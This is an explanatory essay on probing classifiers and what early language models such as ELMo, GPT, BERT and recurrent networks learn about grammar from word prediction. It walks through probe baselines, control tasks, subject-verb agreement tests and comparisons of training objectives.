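# What early probing of language models showed about learning structure from word prediction

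## What the claim says and how a probe tests it

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from the words around them. Three language models from 2018, ELMo, GPT and BERT, improved software for question answering, sentiment analysis and similar tasks, and researchers wanted to know why. One explanation was that the networks had learned grammar from predicting words, without being taught it. To test this, researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, on the numbers the networks compute for each word, and measured how well the probes could identify parts of speech and grammatical relations. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, concluded that such networks "are learning much more about the structure of language than previously appreciated". Others later extended the claim to say that larger systems learn models of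 the world, and some took it as a reason to expect that examining a network's internals could make AI safer.

### Three ways to predict a word

During training, the network takes in some text and assigns each word in its vocabulary a probability of filling a hidden position. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its calculations, to make the right word more probable. The right word comes from the text itself, so the procedure needs only a large amount of ordinary writing.

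Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, built ELMo out of two language models that run in opposite directions. The forward model predicts each word from the words before it, and the backward model predicts it from the words after it. Training maximises the sum of the two over every position k in a text of N words:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log p_{\text{fwd}}(t_k) \; + \; \sum_{k=1}^{N} \log p_{\text{bwd}}(t_k)$$

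Here $t_k$ is the word at position k, $p_{\text{fwd}}$ is the probability the forward model gives it after reading everything to its left, and $p_{\text{bwd}}$ is the probability the backward model gives it after reading everything to its right. The two directions share the weights that turn words into numbers and numbers into predictions. Each has its own LSTM, a type of network that reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. Neither direction uses the words on both sides when predicting a word.

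OpenAI's GPT has only the left-to-right direction. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, trained it on more than 7,000 unpublished books to maximise

$$\sum_{i} \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1})$$

which is the (log) probability of each word given the k words before it. GPT is a Transformer, a network in which the calculation for one word draws directly on other words, near or far, with no running summary in between. In GPT those other words always lie to the left.

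Google's BERT is also a Transformer, but it processes each word using the words on both sides. This rules out ordinary next-word prediction, because in a network with many layers, information about the word to predict would leak back in through its neighbours. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, instead picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random and trained the network to recover them. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a special marker and 10% with random tokens, and left the other 10% unchanged. They also trained BERT to predict whether one stretch of text really followed another, which was true half the time.

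To predict "was" in "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", GPT uses "The chef who ran to the store". ELMo's forward model uses the same words, and its backward model uses only "out of food". BERT uses both sides at once. So BERT's results, a large part of the evidence on probing, are strictly speaking about filling in hidden words. Devlin and colleagues say they did not use a left-to-right or right-to-left language model to train BERT. The difference also affects what a probe could find, because GPT's numbers for "chef" cannot reflect the verb "was", which comes six words later, while BERT's can.

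### Vectors without labels

Between input and prediction, each network computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every word at every layer. This vector is the word's representation at that layer. It has 1,024 entries in ELMo, 768 in GPT, and 768 or 1,024 in BERT, depending on the version. Older methods gave each word one fixed vector, so "walk" had the same vector in "a long walk" and "they walk home". ELMo, GPT and BERT are contextual encoders, which means the vector they give a word also depends on the words around it.

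Nobody assigns a meaning such as "verb" to any entry in the vector, and the training text doesn't mark which words are verbs. Linguists have added these labels by hand to other collections of text. The best known, the Penn Treebank, covers about 40,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. None of the three prediction objectives uses such labels.

*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a Stanford NLP Group blog post about one early probe, uses an example to explain why a network's vectors might encode grammar. A story begins, "The chef who went to the store was out of food." The chef is the one out of food, so the story is much more likely to continue with the chef stocking up and returning to the restaurant than with the chef finding no food and trying the next store. But the opening also contains the string "the store was out of food", so a network will predict the continuation better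 if it links "was" to "chef" and not to "store". This is an argument that grammar would be useful for prediction, but it leaves open whether any given network learned it.

### Freezing the network and training the probe

A probing experiment runs as follows.

1. Freeze the encoder, so that nothing in the experiment can change its weights.
2. Run it over sentences that people have labelled, for instance with a part of speech for every word, and store each word's vector at some chosen layer.
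3. Train a classifier to predict the label from the stored vector.
4. Score the classifier on sentences that were not in its training data.

Freezing the weights matters because people usually adapt GPT or BERT to a labelled task by training the whole network further. Doing that with grammatical labels would teach it grammar, so the experiment could no longer show what the network had learned from word prediction alone. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) also gave the probe only the vectors for the word or phrase in question, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come through the encoder.

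In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) writes the encoder as $f$, its output at layer $l$ for a text $x$ as $f_l(x)$, and the probe as a function $g$ from $f_l(x)$ to some property $z$. The probe's score can change with the encoder, the text used to train the encoder, the probe, or the labelled data used to train the probe.

The simplest common probe is linear. It computes $\text{softmax}(Ah + b)$, where $h$ is the word's vector, $A$ and $b$ hold the probe's weights, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. With the Penn Treebank's 45 part-of-speech tags and ELMo's 1,024-entry vectors, $A$ contains 46,080 weights.

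Two entries and two labels are enough to see it work. Suppose an encoder produced these (invented) vectors:

| Word | Vector | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| chef | (3, 1) | noun |
| store | (4, 2) | noun |
| ran | (1, 3) | verb |
| ate | (2, 4) | verb |

The probe computes a score $s = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b$ and converts it to a probability of "noun" with the formula $1/(1 + e^{-s})$. A positive score means noun and a negative one means verb. Start with all weights at zero. Every word then scores 0 and gets a probability of 0.5, which is 0.5 too low for the nouns and 0.5 too high for the verbs. The training rule multiplies each word's error by its vector and adds up the results:

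0.5 × (3, 1) + 0.5 × (4, 2) − 0.5 × (1, 3) − 0.5 × (2, 4) = (2, −2)

A step of half that size sets the weights to (1, −1). The errors cancel in the update to $b$, so it stays at zero. The probe then computes $s = x_1 - x_2$. Both nouns score 2, which gives a 0.88 probability of being a noun, and both verbs score −2, which gives 0.12. The probe's decision boundary is the diagonal line $x_1 = x_2$, with the nouns on one side and the verbs on the other.

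We then test the probe on new sentences. If the encoder gives "walk" the vector (3, 2) in "a long walk" and (2, 3) in "they walk home", the probe scores them 1 and −1 and classifies both correctly. Real experiments do the same with hundreds of dimensions and tens of thousands of sentences.

### What to compare a score with

A probe's accuracy can't be judged high or low on its own, as Belinkov illustrates with a hypothetical score of 87.8%. Most words nearly always belong to one part of speech, so a probe could score well by memorizing that "chef" goes with "noun" and "ate" with "verb", without using context. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that simply maps the vector for "walk" to "verb".

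The lexical baseline measures how well the same kind of probe does on word vectors that carry no context. Tenney and colleagues took these vectors from the bottom of each encoder, where ELMo, GPT and BERT turn words or pieces of words into numbers before mixing in information from their neighbours. In the toy example, such a probe would receive the same vector for both uses of "walk", so whatever its weights, it would give both the same label and get exactly one right.

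Beating the lexical baseline shows that context helped, but not that the encoder learned anything from its training, because a network's architecture mixes neighbouring words together even when its weights are random. A probe on such a network could learn from its own labelled data that a vector with traces of "the" from the position before it usually belongs to a noun. The random-encoder baseline controls for this by using the same architecture with untrained contextual weights. Tenney and colleagues made one from ELMo by replacing all the weights above the word-vector layer with random orthonormal matrices, which, roughly speaking, rotate vectors without stretching them.

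Suppose a probe scores 80 on plain word vectors, 86 on the random encoder and 90 on the trained one. Context adds ten points, six from the architecture and four from training the contextual layers. Those four points don't include what the network learned about individual words from prediction, because the randomised ELMo keeps its trained word vectors.

Neither comparison shows how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own learning rather than from the model's representations, so Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, added tasks with random labels that a probe can solve only by memorising. The concern has persisted since those early models and appears again in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety.

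### From word labels to trees

Parts of speech belong to single words, but the stronger versions of the claim are about how words fit together, and a dependency tree is the usual way to show this. The tree links every word except one, the root, to the word it depends on. "The chef who ran to the store was out of food" has eleven words, so it has ten links, including one from "chef" to "was" and one from "ran" to "chef". "Store" is right next to "was" in the sentence but at least three links away in the tree, while "chef" is six places from "was" but directly linked to it.

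A probe can be tested on syntax trees with an easier task, naming the links between words, or a harder one, finding them. Tenney and colleagues gave their probe both ends of a link and asked for its type. For "Atmosphere" and "fun" in "Atmosphere is always fun", the right answer is "nominal subject". Hewitt and Liang's probes had to find the links by picking out, for each word, the word it depends on. A probe that scores well at naming links may not be able to find them, and Tenney and colleagues warn that their scores are not comparable with those of systems that do both.

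### Four statements in one

The claim that predicting words builds structured knowledge runs together four statements:

- A probe can read the structure out of the representations.
- Training on word prediction put it there.
- The representations hold it in a simple form.
- The model uses it to predict words.

To show that the structure can be read out, a probe must score well on new sentences and clearly beat the lexical baseline. This is weaker evidence of knowledge than it sounds, because a trained reader can also work out a sentence's grammar from its bare text, and nobody would say the text knows grammar. Hewitt and Liang make the general point that if a vector preserves everything about its input, a powerful enough probe with enough labelled data can learn any task from it. The Stanford NLP Group's post accordingly treats probes as testing whether the model encodes X in a way that the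 particular probe can extract, which is a different question from "does my model learn X".

An experimenter needs the random-encoder baseline to attribute a probe's result to training, and attributing it to prediction in particular also requires networks of the same design, trained on the same text with different objectives, such as translating a sentence instead of predicting its words. Comparing ELMo, GPT and BERT with one another can't isolate the effect of the objective, because they also differ in architecture and in the amount and kind of text they were trained on. BERT was trained on its hidden-word and next-sentence tasks together, so a good score for BERT cannot by itself be credited to either task, and it provides little evidence about next-word prediction.

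To test whether the form is simple, researchers restrict the probe, usually to weighted sums, as in the toy example. Suppose the encoder had put a noun at (3, 3) and verbs at (1, 3) and (5, 3). The noun lies exactly halfway between the verbs, so any linear score for it is the average of theirs. If both verbs score below zero, the noun must too. No linear probe can separate the noun from the verbs, though a probe with an extra layer easily could. A linear probe's failure therefore doesn't prove that the information is missing. Its success is more informative, and some researchers have taken it as a hint that the network relies on the feature, reasoning that a complicated probe may construct features the network never uses.

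A probe's score can only hint that a model uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov points out that the encoder and the probe learn in two separate steps, and that once the vectors are saved, the experiment no longer involves the encoder's own task. A probe's score therefore doesn't depend on what the model would have predicted. Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention, which means changing the representation and observing the output. Given "The chefs who ran to the store", a model should give "were" a higher probability than "was". An experimenter could find the direction in the vector for "chefs" that a probe uses to tell plural from singular, push the vector towards singular, and check whether "was" becomes more likely than "were". If it does, that is evidence that the model uses the information. If it doesn't, the model may not use what the probe found,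 or it may also hold the same information elsewhere.

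## 1990–2018: Signs of grammar in networks trained to predict words

The idea that a network could learn grammar by predicting words is much older than ELMo. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained small networks to predict the next item in a sequence and then examined the vectors they computed. These networks were recurrent, meaning that at each step they received the current word and a copy of their internal vector from the previous step, so every vector carried information about earlier words. The LSTMs inside ELMo are a later variant of this design.

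### Nouns and verbs from made-up sentences

For his main experiment on words, Elman wrote a program that produced 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate" and "girl eat bread", from a vocabulary of 29. Each word entered the network as 31 digits, all 0 except for a 1 in a position unique to that word, so nothing in the input showed that "cat" is more like "mouse" than like "smash". The network went through the stream of sentences six times, with no markers between them. It couldn't predict every word correctly, because several words can follow a word such as "woman", but its predictions came close to the proportions in which the possible next words occurred.

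Elman then froze the weights, ran the sentences through the network again and averaged the vectors for each word over all its occurrences. A clustering program arranged these averages into a tree by similarity. The first split separated verbs from nouns. Verbs divided further by whether they take an object. Nouns divided into animate and inanimate, with people separated from animals and food from breakable things. The network had been trained without labels for any of these categories.

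Tony Plate pointed out that the averages for "cat" and "mouse" could come out alike even in a network that had learned nothing, because a word's vector depends partly on the words before it, and nouns tend to follow the same words as other nouns. In reply, Elman clustered all of the roughly 27,000 individual vectors. He got the same tree, and no occurrence of a word fell in another word's branch. The averages were therefore a fair summary of the individual vectors, but this result doesn't show how much of the tree an untrained network would have produced, which a random-encoder baseline measures.

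He also replaced "man" everywhere with a new word, "zog", and ran the frozen network again. "Zog" took the place of "man" in the tree. Training had never adjusted the weights for the digit representing "zog", so its position must have come from the words before it. This is an impressive guess about an unknown word, but it is also the effect Plate described.

The program that generated the sentences had the categories built in, so the experiment showed that a network could recover them from word order alone in a very regular language. *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1988) had reported a similar result for strings of symbols from a small artificial grammar. Both experiments showed little about real text, where sentences are longer and the clues to a word's role can be many words away.

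### The keys to the cabinet

Subject-verb agreement in English is a convenient test of whether a network has learned grammatical structure. A present-tense verb agrees with its subject in number, even when another noun is closer to the verb. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", a network that matched the verb to the nearest noun would predict "is" instead of "are". Linguists call "cabinet" an attractor because it stands between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number.

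Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, collected about 1.35 million subject-verb agreement problems from Wikipedia and trained small LSTMs on some of them in several ways. They trained one LSTM to read each sentence up to the verb and predict whether the verb was singular or plural. They trained another only to predict the next word, then checked whether it gave the correct form of the verb ("write" or "writes") a higher probability than the wrong one.

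The directly supervised LSTM made mistakes in 0.83% of cases and the language model in 6.78%. These rates are low partly because most of the cases were easy. Even a network that saw only the common nouns of each sentence, and was trained on the right answers, made mistakes in just 4.2%. Sentences with attractors were a better test. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the supervised network's error rate rose to about 6%, and with four attractors it reached 17.6%. The language model did worse than chance on the hardest sentences, so the attractors were leading it to the wrong answer.

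The 50-unit language model may have been too small, so Linzen and colleagues also tried a Google language model with 1.04 billion weights, trained on a billion words. With a single attractor, it chose the wrong verb form 28.5% of the time, compared with 32.6% for the small model on the same sentences. They concluded that LSTMs can learn a good deal of grammar when they are given the right answers in training, but that word prediction alone is not enough.

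### Nonsense sentences and a different verdict

Two years later Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, including Linzen, came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018). They trained LSTMs only to predict the next word, on 90 million words and punctuation marks of Wikipedia text in each of four languages, and tested them on agreement between words separated by at least three others.

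They also dealt with a weakness in the earlier test. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a network could get the verb right by linking barking with dogs, without using grammar. So they made nine nonsense sentences from each real one, replacing every noun, verb, adjective and adverb with a random word of the same grammatical form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The paper's title refers to Noam Chomsky's example of a grammatical but meaningless sentence, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously".

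The table gives the percentage of correct choices. Guessing the more common form means always picking whichever of the two verb or adjective forms appears more often in the training text.

| Language | Real test sentences | Commoner form, nonsense | LSTM with five-word window, nonsense | Full LSTM, nonsense | Full LSTM, real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italian | 119 | 54.1 | 78.0 | 85.5 | 92.1 |
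| English | 41 | 42.5 | 58.2 | 74.1 | 81.0 |
| Hebrew | 373 | 63.1 | 77.5 | 80.8 | 94.7 |
| Russian | 442 | 54.0 | 85.7 | 88.8 | 96.1 |

The full LSTM scored 7 to 14 points lower on nonsense sentences than on real ones, but it still did far better than the simple guess. Native Italian speakers, tested on the same Italian sentences as the network, scored 94.5% on the real ones and 88.4% on the nonsense ones, only about three points better than the network. The people and the network also tended to do worse on the same sentences.

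Some of these results are not evidence of long-distance grammar. In Hebrew and Russian, an LSTM that could see only five words at a time scored within about three points of the full LSTM on nonsense sentences. An average of 3.6 words separated the agreeing words in Hebrew, so both would often have fitted inside the five-word window. In English, the full LSTM's advantage was 16 points, but that figure is based on 41 original sentences.

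The better evidence for English comes from a rerun of Linzen's older test. Gulordava and colleagues tested their English model on several thousand sentences from that test, including all the usable ones with three or four attractors, after removing any that appeared in the model's training text. Their model made far fewer mistakes than the Google model and came close to the accuracy of Linzen's supervised network.

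Linzen and colleagues had shown that two particular language models failed, so a single success by Gulordava and colleagues was enough to overturn the general claim that prediction can't teach agreement. It is less clear why their model succeeded. Size alone doesn't explain it, since Google's model had 8,192 units in each layer and Gulordava's had at most 650. Gulordava and colleagues credited careful tuning, having trained 68 versions per language and kept the five that predicted text best, but they left the exact cause open. The training text may also have mattered, because their model learned from Wikipedia, where Linzen's sentences came from, and Google's did not.

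They also found that the versions that predicted text better were better at agreement, with correlations from 0.55 in Hebrew to 0.78 in English. That fits the argument that grammar is useful for prediction, though a larger network might simply be better at both.

### A rule or a shortcut?

Replacing the words in a sentence removes clues from meaning but leaves the nouns in the same order. The 2019 review *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* calls Gulordava's evidence indirect for this kind of reason. It cites critics who suspected the networks of using shallow rules of thumb, such as giving every verb the number of the first noun. That rule gets "The keys to the cabinet are" right without using sentence structure.

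Researchers can use specially written sentences to test whether a network follows the grammar or a simpler rule, such as matching each verb to the first noun or the nearest one. In "The farmer that the parents love swims", the first-noun rule gives the right form for "swims" but the wrong one for "love", while the nearest-noun rule gives the wrong form for "swims". According to the review *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), Marvin and Linzen tested LSTMs on sentences like this in 2018 and found that they did poorly at the final verb. This suggests that the LSTMs hadn't fully learned the grammar, but a first-noun rule wouldn't explain the errors either. The review attributes them to the rarity of such sentences in ordinary text.

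Long-distance agreement has since become a standard test of what networks learn about language, as *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* (2021) describes. The failures above are from 2018 LSTMs and may not carry over to Transformers trained on far more text. Current systems write long sentences with few agreement errors. But fluent prose is a weak test because, as Linzen and colleagues noted in 2016, most sentences are easy and a model can get them right with a flawed rule.

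All of these agreement results are behavioural evidence. The experimenter looks only at the probabilities the network gives to words, so there is no probe that might have learned the grammar by itself, and the result is directly about what the network does when it predicts. Such a test can't easily show how the network arrives at its choice, but looking inside the network can help. Lakretz and colleagues, whose work the 2019 review describes, disabled parts of Gulordava's network and found that very few of its units carried grammatical number over long distances.

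### One unit for sentiment

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found a more striking case at OpenAI, though it concerned meaning rather than grammar. They trained an LSTM with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte, which is roughly the next letter in English. They then trained a linear probe on its vectors to tell positive reviews from negative ones, using a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero.

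The probe relied heavily on a single unit. A simple cutoff on that unit's value classified 92.30% of film reviews from the website IMDB correctly, and a probe with access to all 4,096 units scored 92.88%. The accuracy was unremarkable, since an older classifier trained on the words and short phrases of labelled reviews scored 91.87%. Unexpectedly, though, a network trained without star ratings as labels had combined many cues to a reviewer's sentiment in one unit.

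Radford and colleagues also held the unit at its positive or negative extreme while the network generated reviews. The reviews matched the setting, with lines such as "Best hammock ever!" at the positive extreme and "A waste of time and money" at the negative. This is evidence that the network used the unit, though it comes from printed samples, and some of the negative reviews include cheerful sentences.

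Radford and colleagues called it an open question why their network stored sentiment so neatly. A reviewer's mood is a good predictor of the next words, and the way an LSTM updates each unit separately may favour storing a feature in one place. They trained the network on product reviews because they wanted good representations of sentiment, and they thought it unrealistic to expect the same from a model trained on novels.

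### The first probes

By then other researchers were already training classifiers on frozen networks, mostly ones trained on tasks other than predicting the next word of a text. In the 2016 paper *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, Shi, Padhi and Knight asked whether a translation system learns the grammar of the language it translates from as a by-product. They found that its encoder, the part that reads the original sentence, had learned some kinds of syntax but not others.

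Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, trained a probe that took a vector representing a whole sentence and two words from that sentence, and predicted which word came first. It scored 70% on vectors made by averaging the sentence's word vectors, even though averaging discards word order. They then trained the probe on the two words alone, using the same reasoning as the lexical baseline two years before anyone probed BERT. Accuracy fell by only about three points, so the probe had mostly learned which words tend to come before others in English. With vectors from an LSTM trained to reproduce its input, the best score was 91%, and removing the vectors caused a large drop.

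Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, probed translation encoders for parts of speech and word forms in Arabic, German, French and Czech. Vectors from the first layer gave better results than either the plain word vectors beneath them or vectors from the second layer, even though adding the second layer improved the translations. They guessed that lower layers represent more of the structure of words and higher layers more of their meaning.

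They also trained a network to reproduce the same Arabic sentences. It did so almost perfectly, yet probes found parts of speech harder to recover from its vectors than from those of the translation encoders. Its vectors must have held nearly everything about the sentence, including grammar, but in a form that a small classifier with one hidden layer could use less well. None of these experiments compared word prediction with translation, so they could not show whether word prediction leaves grammar in a more usable form.

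## 2018: Comparing word prediction with other training tasks

To test whether word prediction in particular teaches grammar, researchers need to compare networks that have the same design and training text but different training tasks. In *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax*, Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018) probed recurrent networks trained on word prediction, translation, parsing and labelling who did what to whom, and found grammatical structure in all of them. But the networks had learned from different collections of text, so differences between them could have come from the text rather than the task. Zhang and Bowman (2018) raised this objection in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does* and compared tasks while holding the type and amount of text constant.

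### Four tasks on the same text

Zhang and Bowman trained two-layer LSTMs on four tasks. In language modeling, the network predicted the next word, and Zhang and Bowman combined a forward and a backward model into a bidirectional one, as in ELMo. The other three tasks used an encoder that read an English sentence and a decoder that wrote text from the encoder's vectors. In translation, the decoder wrote the sentence in German. In skip-thought, it wrote the sentences before and after. In autoencoding, it wrote the same sentence again.

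The training text was news and discussions of news from a 2016 translation competition. Networks for all four tasks were trained on 1 million and 5 million sentences. Translation stopped at 5 million because it needs sentence pairs, while the other tasks went up to 63 million. Zhang and Bowman then froze the networks and trained probes with one hidden layer of 1,000 units on the encoders' vectors.

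The probes predicted each word's part of speech, from 45 possible tags, and its supertag from Combinatory Categorial Grammar (CCG). CCG is a theory in which a word's label specifies what the word can combine with. In "She was running the office", the supertag of "the" is NP/N, meaning it takes a noun on its right and forms a noun phrase. The supertag of "running" is (S\NP)/NP, meaning it takes a noun phrase on its right ("the office"), then one on its left ("she"), and forms a sentence.

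Supertags contain much more grammatical information than part-of-speech tags. "Ran" is a past-tense verb in both "the chef ran" and "the chef ran the kitchen", but its supertag differs because it has an object only in the second. The data had 1,327 supertags. The correct sequence of supertags for a sentence leaves only a few ways to parse it.

The table gives the percentage of words that the probes labelled correctly from each encoder's best contextual layer. The last row is a baseline that gives every word its most common label in the probe's training data.

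| Encoder | Sentences used to train it | Part of speech, all probe data | Supertag, all probe data | Part of speech, 1% of probe data | Supertag, 1% of probe data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bidirectional language model | 1 million | 96.4 | 92.5 | 93.8 | 82.8 |
| Bidirectional language model | 63 million | 96.9 | 93.1 | 94.8 | 83.9 |
| Forward language model | 63 million | 95.4 | 84.9 | 93.3 | 76.2 |
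| Translation | 5 million | 96.0 | 92.2 | 92.9 | 81.2 |
| Skip-thought | 63 million | 95.6 | 90.3 | 90.2 | 78.4 |
| Autoencoder | 63 million | 91.8 | 83.2 | 80.6 | 68.6 |
| Untrained LSTM | none | 93.8 | 85.4 | 74.5 | 62.0 |
| Most common label | none | 89.9 | 71.6 | 81.8 | 62.3 |

The bidirectional language model trained on 1 million sentences beat the translation encoder trained on 5 million and the skip-thought encoder trained on 63 million. The paper's title is based on this result, but the lead over translation is only 0.4 points for parts of speech and 0.3 for supertags. It grows to 0.9 and 1.6 points when the probe is trained on only 1% of its labelled data. Translation evidently teaches most of the same grammar, so the result isn't evidence that the grammar comes specifically from word prediction.

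Autoencoding did worst, and with probes trained on all the data, the autoencoders scored lower than an untrained LSTM. A network can reproduce a sentence by copying its words without learning how they fit together, which agrees with Belinkov and colleagues' earlier result for networks that reproduced Arabic sentences. So what a network has to predict matters, as well as how much text it has seen.

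The forward language model, the one most like GPT, scored slightly below the untrained LSTM on supertags, though it was 14 points ahead with 1% of the probe data. The comparison is unfair to the forward model because the untrained LSTM reads in both directions, while the forward model can't see whether an object follows "ran". Still, the best evidence in this experiment comes from a pair of models that together read the whole sentence, so we can't assume it applies to a model that only reads from left to right.

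### Why an untrained network scores so well

The untrained LSTM's weights were random numbers between −0.1 and 0.1, but with all of the probe data, it came within about 3 points of the best language model on parts of speech and 8 points on supertags. It also beat the most-common-label baseline by almost 14 points on supertags. If Zhang and Bowman had compared their language models only with that baseline, training would have appeared to improve the supertag score by nearly three times as much as it did.

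They then cut the probe's training data to 1% of the sentences, or a few hundred. The untrained LSTM now scored below the most-common-label baseline, by 7 points on parts of speech and less than a point on supertags. The best language model lost only 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags, and its lead over the untrained LSTM grew to more than 20 points on both tasks.

Zhang and Bowman argue that the probe was memorising. A network with random weights still mixes each word with its neighbours, so a probe given enough labelled sentences can memorise which label goes with which combination of words. A few hundred sentences contain too few combinations for this to work. The trained network already groups words into something like grammatical categories, so its probe needs far fewer examples.

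If the untrained network does well because its vectors preserve the identities of neighbouring words, a probe should be able to recover those words from the vectors. Zhang and Bowman tested this by training new probes to take the vector for one word and name the word a fixed number of places away. For example, given the vector for "NLP" in "I love NLP", a probe for the word two places to the left should output "I". The untrained LSTMs did better on this task than every trained one.

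The trained networks therefore held less information about exactly which words were nearby, but gave better predictions of grammatical labels. This is good evidence that their advantage doesn't come from memorised neighbours. The test is incomplete, though, because Zhang and Bowman used only words that occurred between 100 and 1,000 times in the *Wall Street Journal* text. This excludes very common words such as "the" and "of", which are among the most useful clues to a neighbour's part of speech. The test also doesn't measure how much a probe memorises when it reads a trained network, which Hewitt and Liang's control tasks later tried to measure.

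Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, offered a reason why training would make neighbouring words harder to recover. A network has limited room in its vectors, so it learns during training to keep what helps with its task and drop the rest, which an untrained network has not done. They trained Transformers on translation, next-word prediction and hidden-word prediction, with the same text, design and starting weights. In the next-word models, information about the current word faded from layer to layer while information about the next word built up. The choice of task also changed the vectors much more than the choice of random starting weights did.

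### One prediction per word

Zhang and Bowman pointed out another possible reason for the language models' success. Training corrects a network based on the errors in its predictions. A language model makes a prediction from every word's vector, so every vector gets its own correction. In the other three tasks, the corrections reach the encoder only through the decoder. The test tasks, part-of-speech tagging and supertagging, also require one prediction per word, and this similarity may have given the language models an advantage regardless of what they had learned about grammar.

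They trained translation networks with and without attention, a mechanism that lets the decoder use each word's vector directly. At 5 million sentences, the encoder's top layer scored 92.2% on supertags with attention and 89.6% without. That fits the idea that a more direct training signal makes each word's vector more useful to a probe. But attention made the top layer of the skip-thought encoders worse, so the directness of the signal can't be the only factor.

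Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) later compared tasks that all make predictions word by word. In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, they trained networks of ELMo's design on twelve tasks, using the same Penn Treebank text each time. One task was bidirectional word prediction, and the other eleven used hand-made labels, including supertags and dependency links. They used linear probes to test each network on a range of other tasks. Word prediction had the best average score, 66.5, but supertagging and labelling dependency links both reached 66.1. For a particular target task, pretraining on a closely related task usually worked better than word prediction.

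Even this narrow win is weak evidence about structure, because the word-prediction network's best single layer was the bottom one, which carries no information about neighbouring words. The network's lead therefore came from what it had learned about individual words. The amount of text made a much larger difference. ELMo itself, trained on about 800 million words and punctuation marks, averaged 78.9. Word prediction can use that much text because nobody has to label it, and this may be a bigger advantage than anything special about the task.

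Liu and colleagues' untrained ELMo averaged 54.4, well below the 60.6 of GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM looked much stronger. The two studies used different tasks, but Zhang and Bowman's probe also had a hidden layer, which makes it easier for a probe to memorise combinations of words than with the linear probe Liu and colleagues used. An untrained baseline depends on the probe as much as a trained network's score does, and this also applies to Tenney and colleagues' random-weight ELMo.

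A later experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that predicting words is what matters. In *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, Alajrami and Aletras (2022) trained BERT-style networks on 2.7 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia, each with one of five objectives. The first network recovered hidden words, which is BERT's usual task. The second spotted words that had been swapped or replaced. The third predicted only the first character of each hidden word. The fourth had to add up the numerical codes of the hidden word's characters and give the remainder after dividing by five, which people could not do by intuition. The fifth had to predict a random number from 0 to 4.

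Alajrami and Aletras probed the networks for nine properties of sentences. The probe for whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural scored 87.4% on the network trained to recover hidden words and 89.1% on the one trained to predict remainders. The probe for the sentence's top-level structure scored 76.9% and 81.4%, respectively. They concluded that the training text and the size of the network could matter more than the training objective.

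In the remainder task, each word has a fixed remainder, so a good way to predict the remainder is to work out which words are likely to fill the gap and then which remainder is most likely. In "the chef ___ out of food", this still requires knowing that a verb such as "was" or "ran" probably belongs there. The network's training signal is a less detailed version of BERT's usual one, so it's not surprising that the network learns similar things.

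The network trained on random numbers is a better control. Its largest version scored 74.3% on the subject's number, about 13 points below ordinary BERT training, but its four-layer version scored 83.8%, within half a point of hidden-word prediction. Because a network can score that well after learning to predict noise, the probe's score on this property isn't good evidence about the training objective, at least in small networks.

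### Different architectures, same task

In *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, Peters and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed the network. They trained four bidirectional language models on the same text, about a billion words of news: LSTMs with two and four layers, a six-layer Transformer, and a 16-layer convolutional network, in which each layer combines each word with others in a window around it. The models predicted words about equally well, with perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between) ranging from 37.5 to 44.5.

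Linear probes recovered similar amounts of grammar from all the architectures. Part-of-speech accuracy was between 97.2% and 97.4%. Peters and colleagues also trained a linear probe to label every phrase in a sentence, such as "the new international space station", using the vectors of the phrase's first and last words. The best layer of each model scored close to 80 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of phrases the probe found with the share of its answers that were right. A probe on GloVe vectors scored 18.1. In all the architectures, lower layers were better for parts of speech and higher layers were better for relations between more distant words.

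This is the evidence for their conclusion that such models, whatever their architecture, learn more about the structure of language than researchers had appreciated. It shows convincingly that grammar in these networks isn't specific to LSTMs. It is less clear how much of that grammar came from training, because the probes' baseline was GloVe rather than an untrained network of each type. GloVe vectors contain nothing about the rest of the sentence, and Zhang and Bowman had found that an untrained network's random mixing of neighbouring words can raise a probe's score a good deal. The gap of more than 60 points is much bigger than the one they attributed to mixing, but it was measured on a different task with a different probe.

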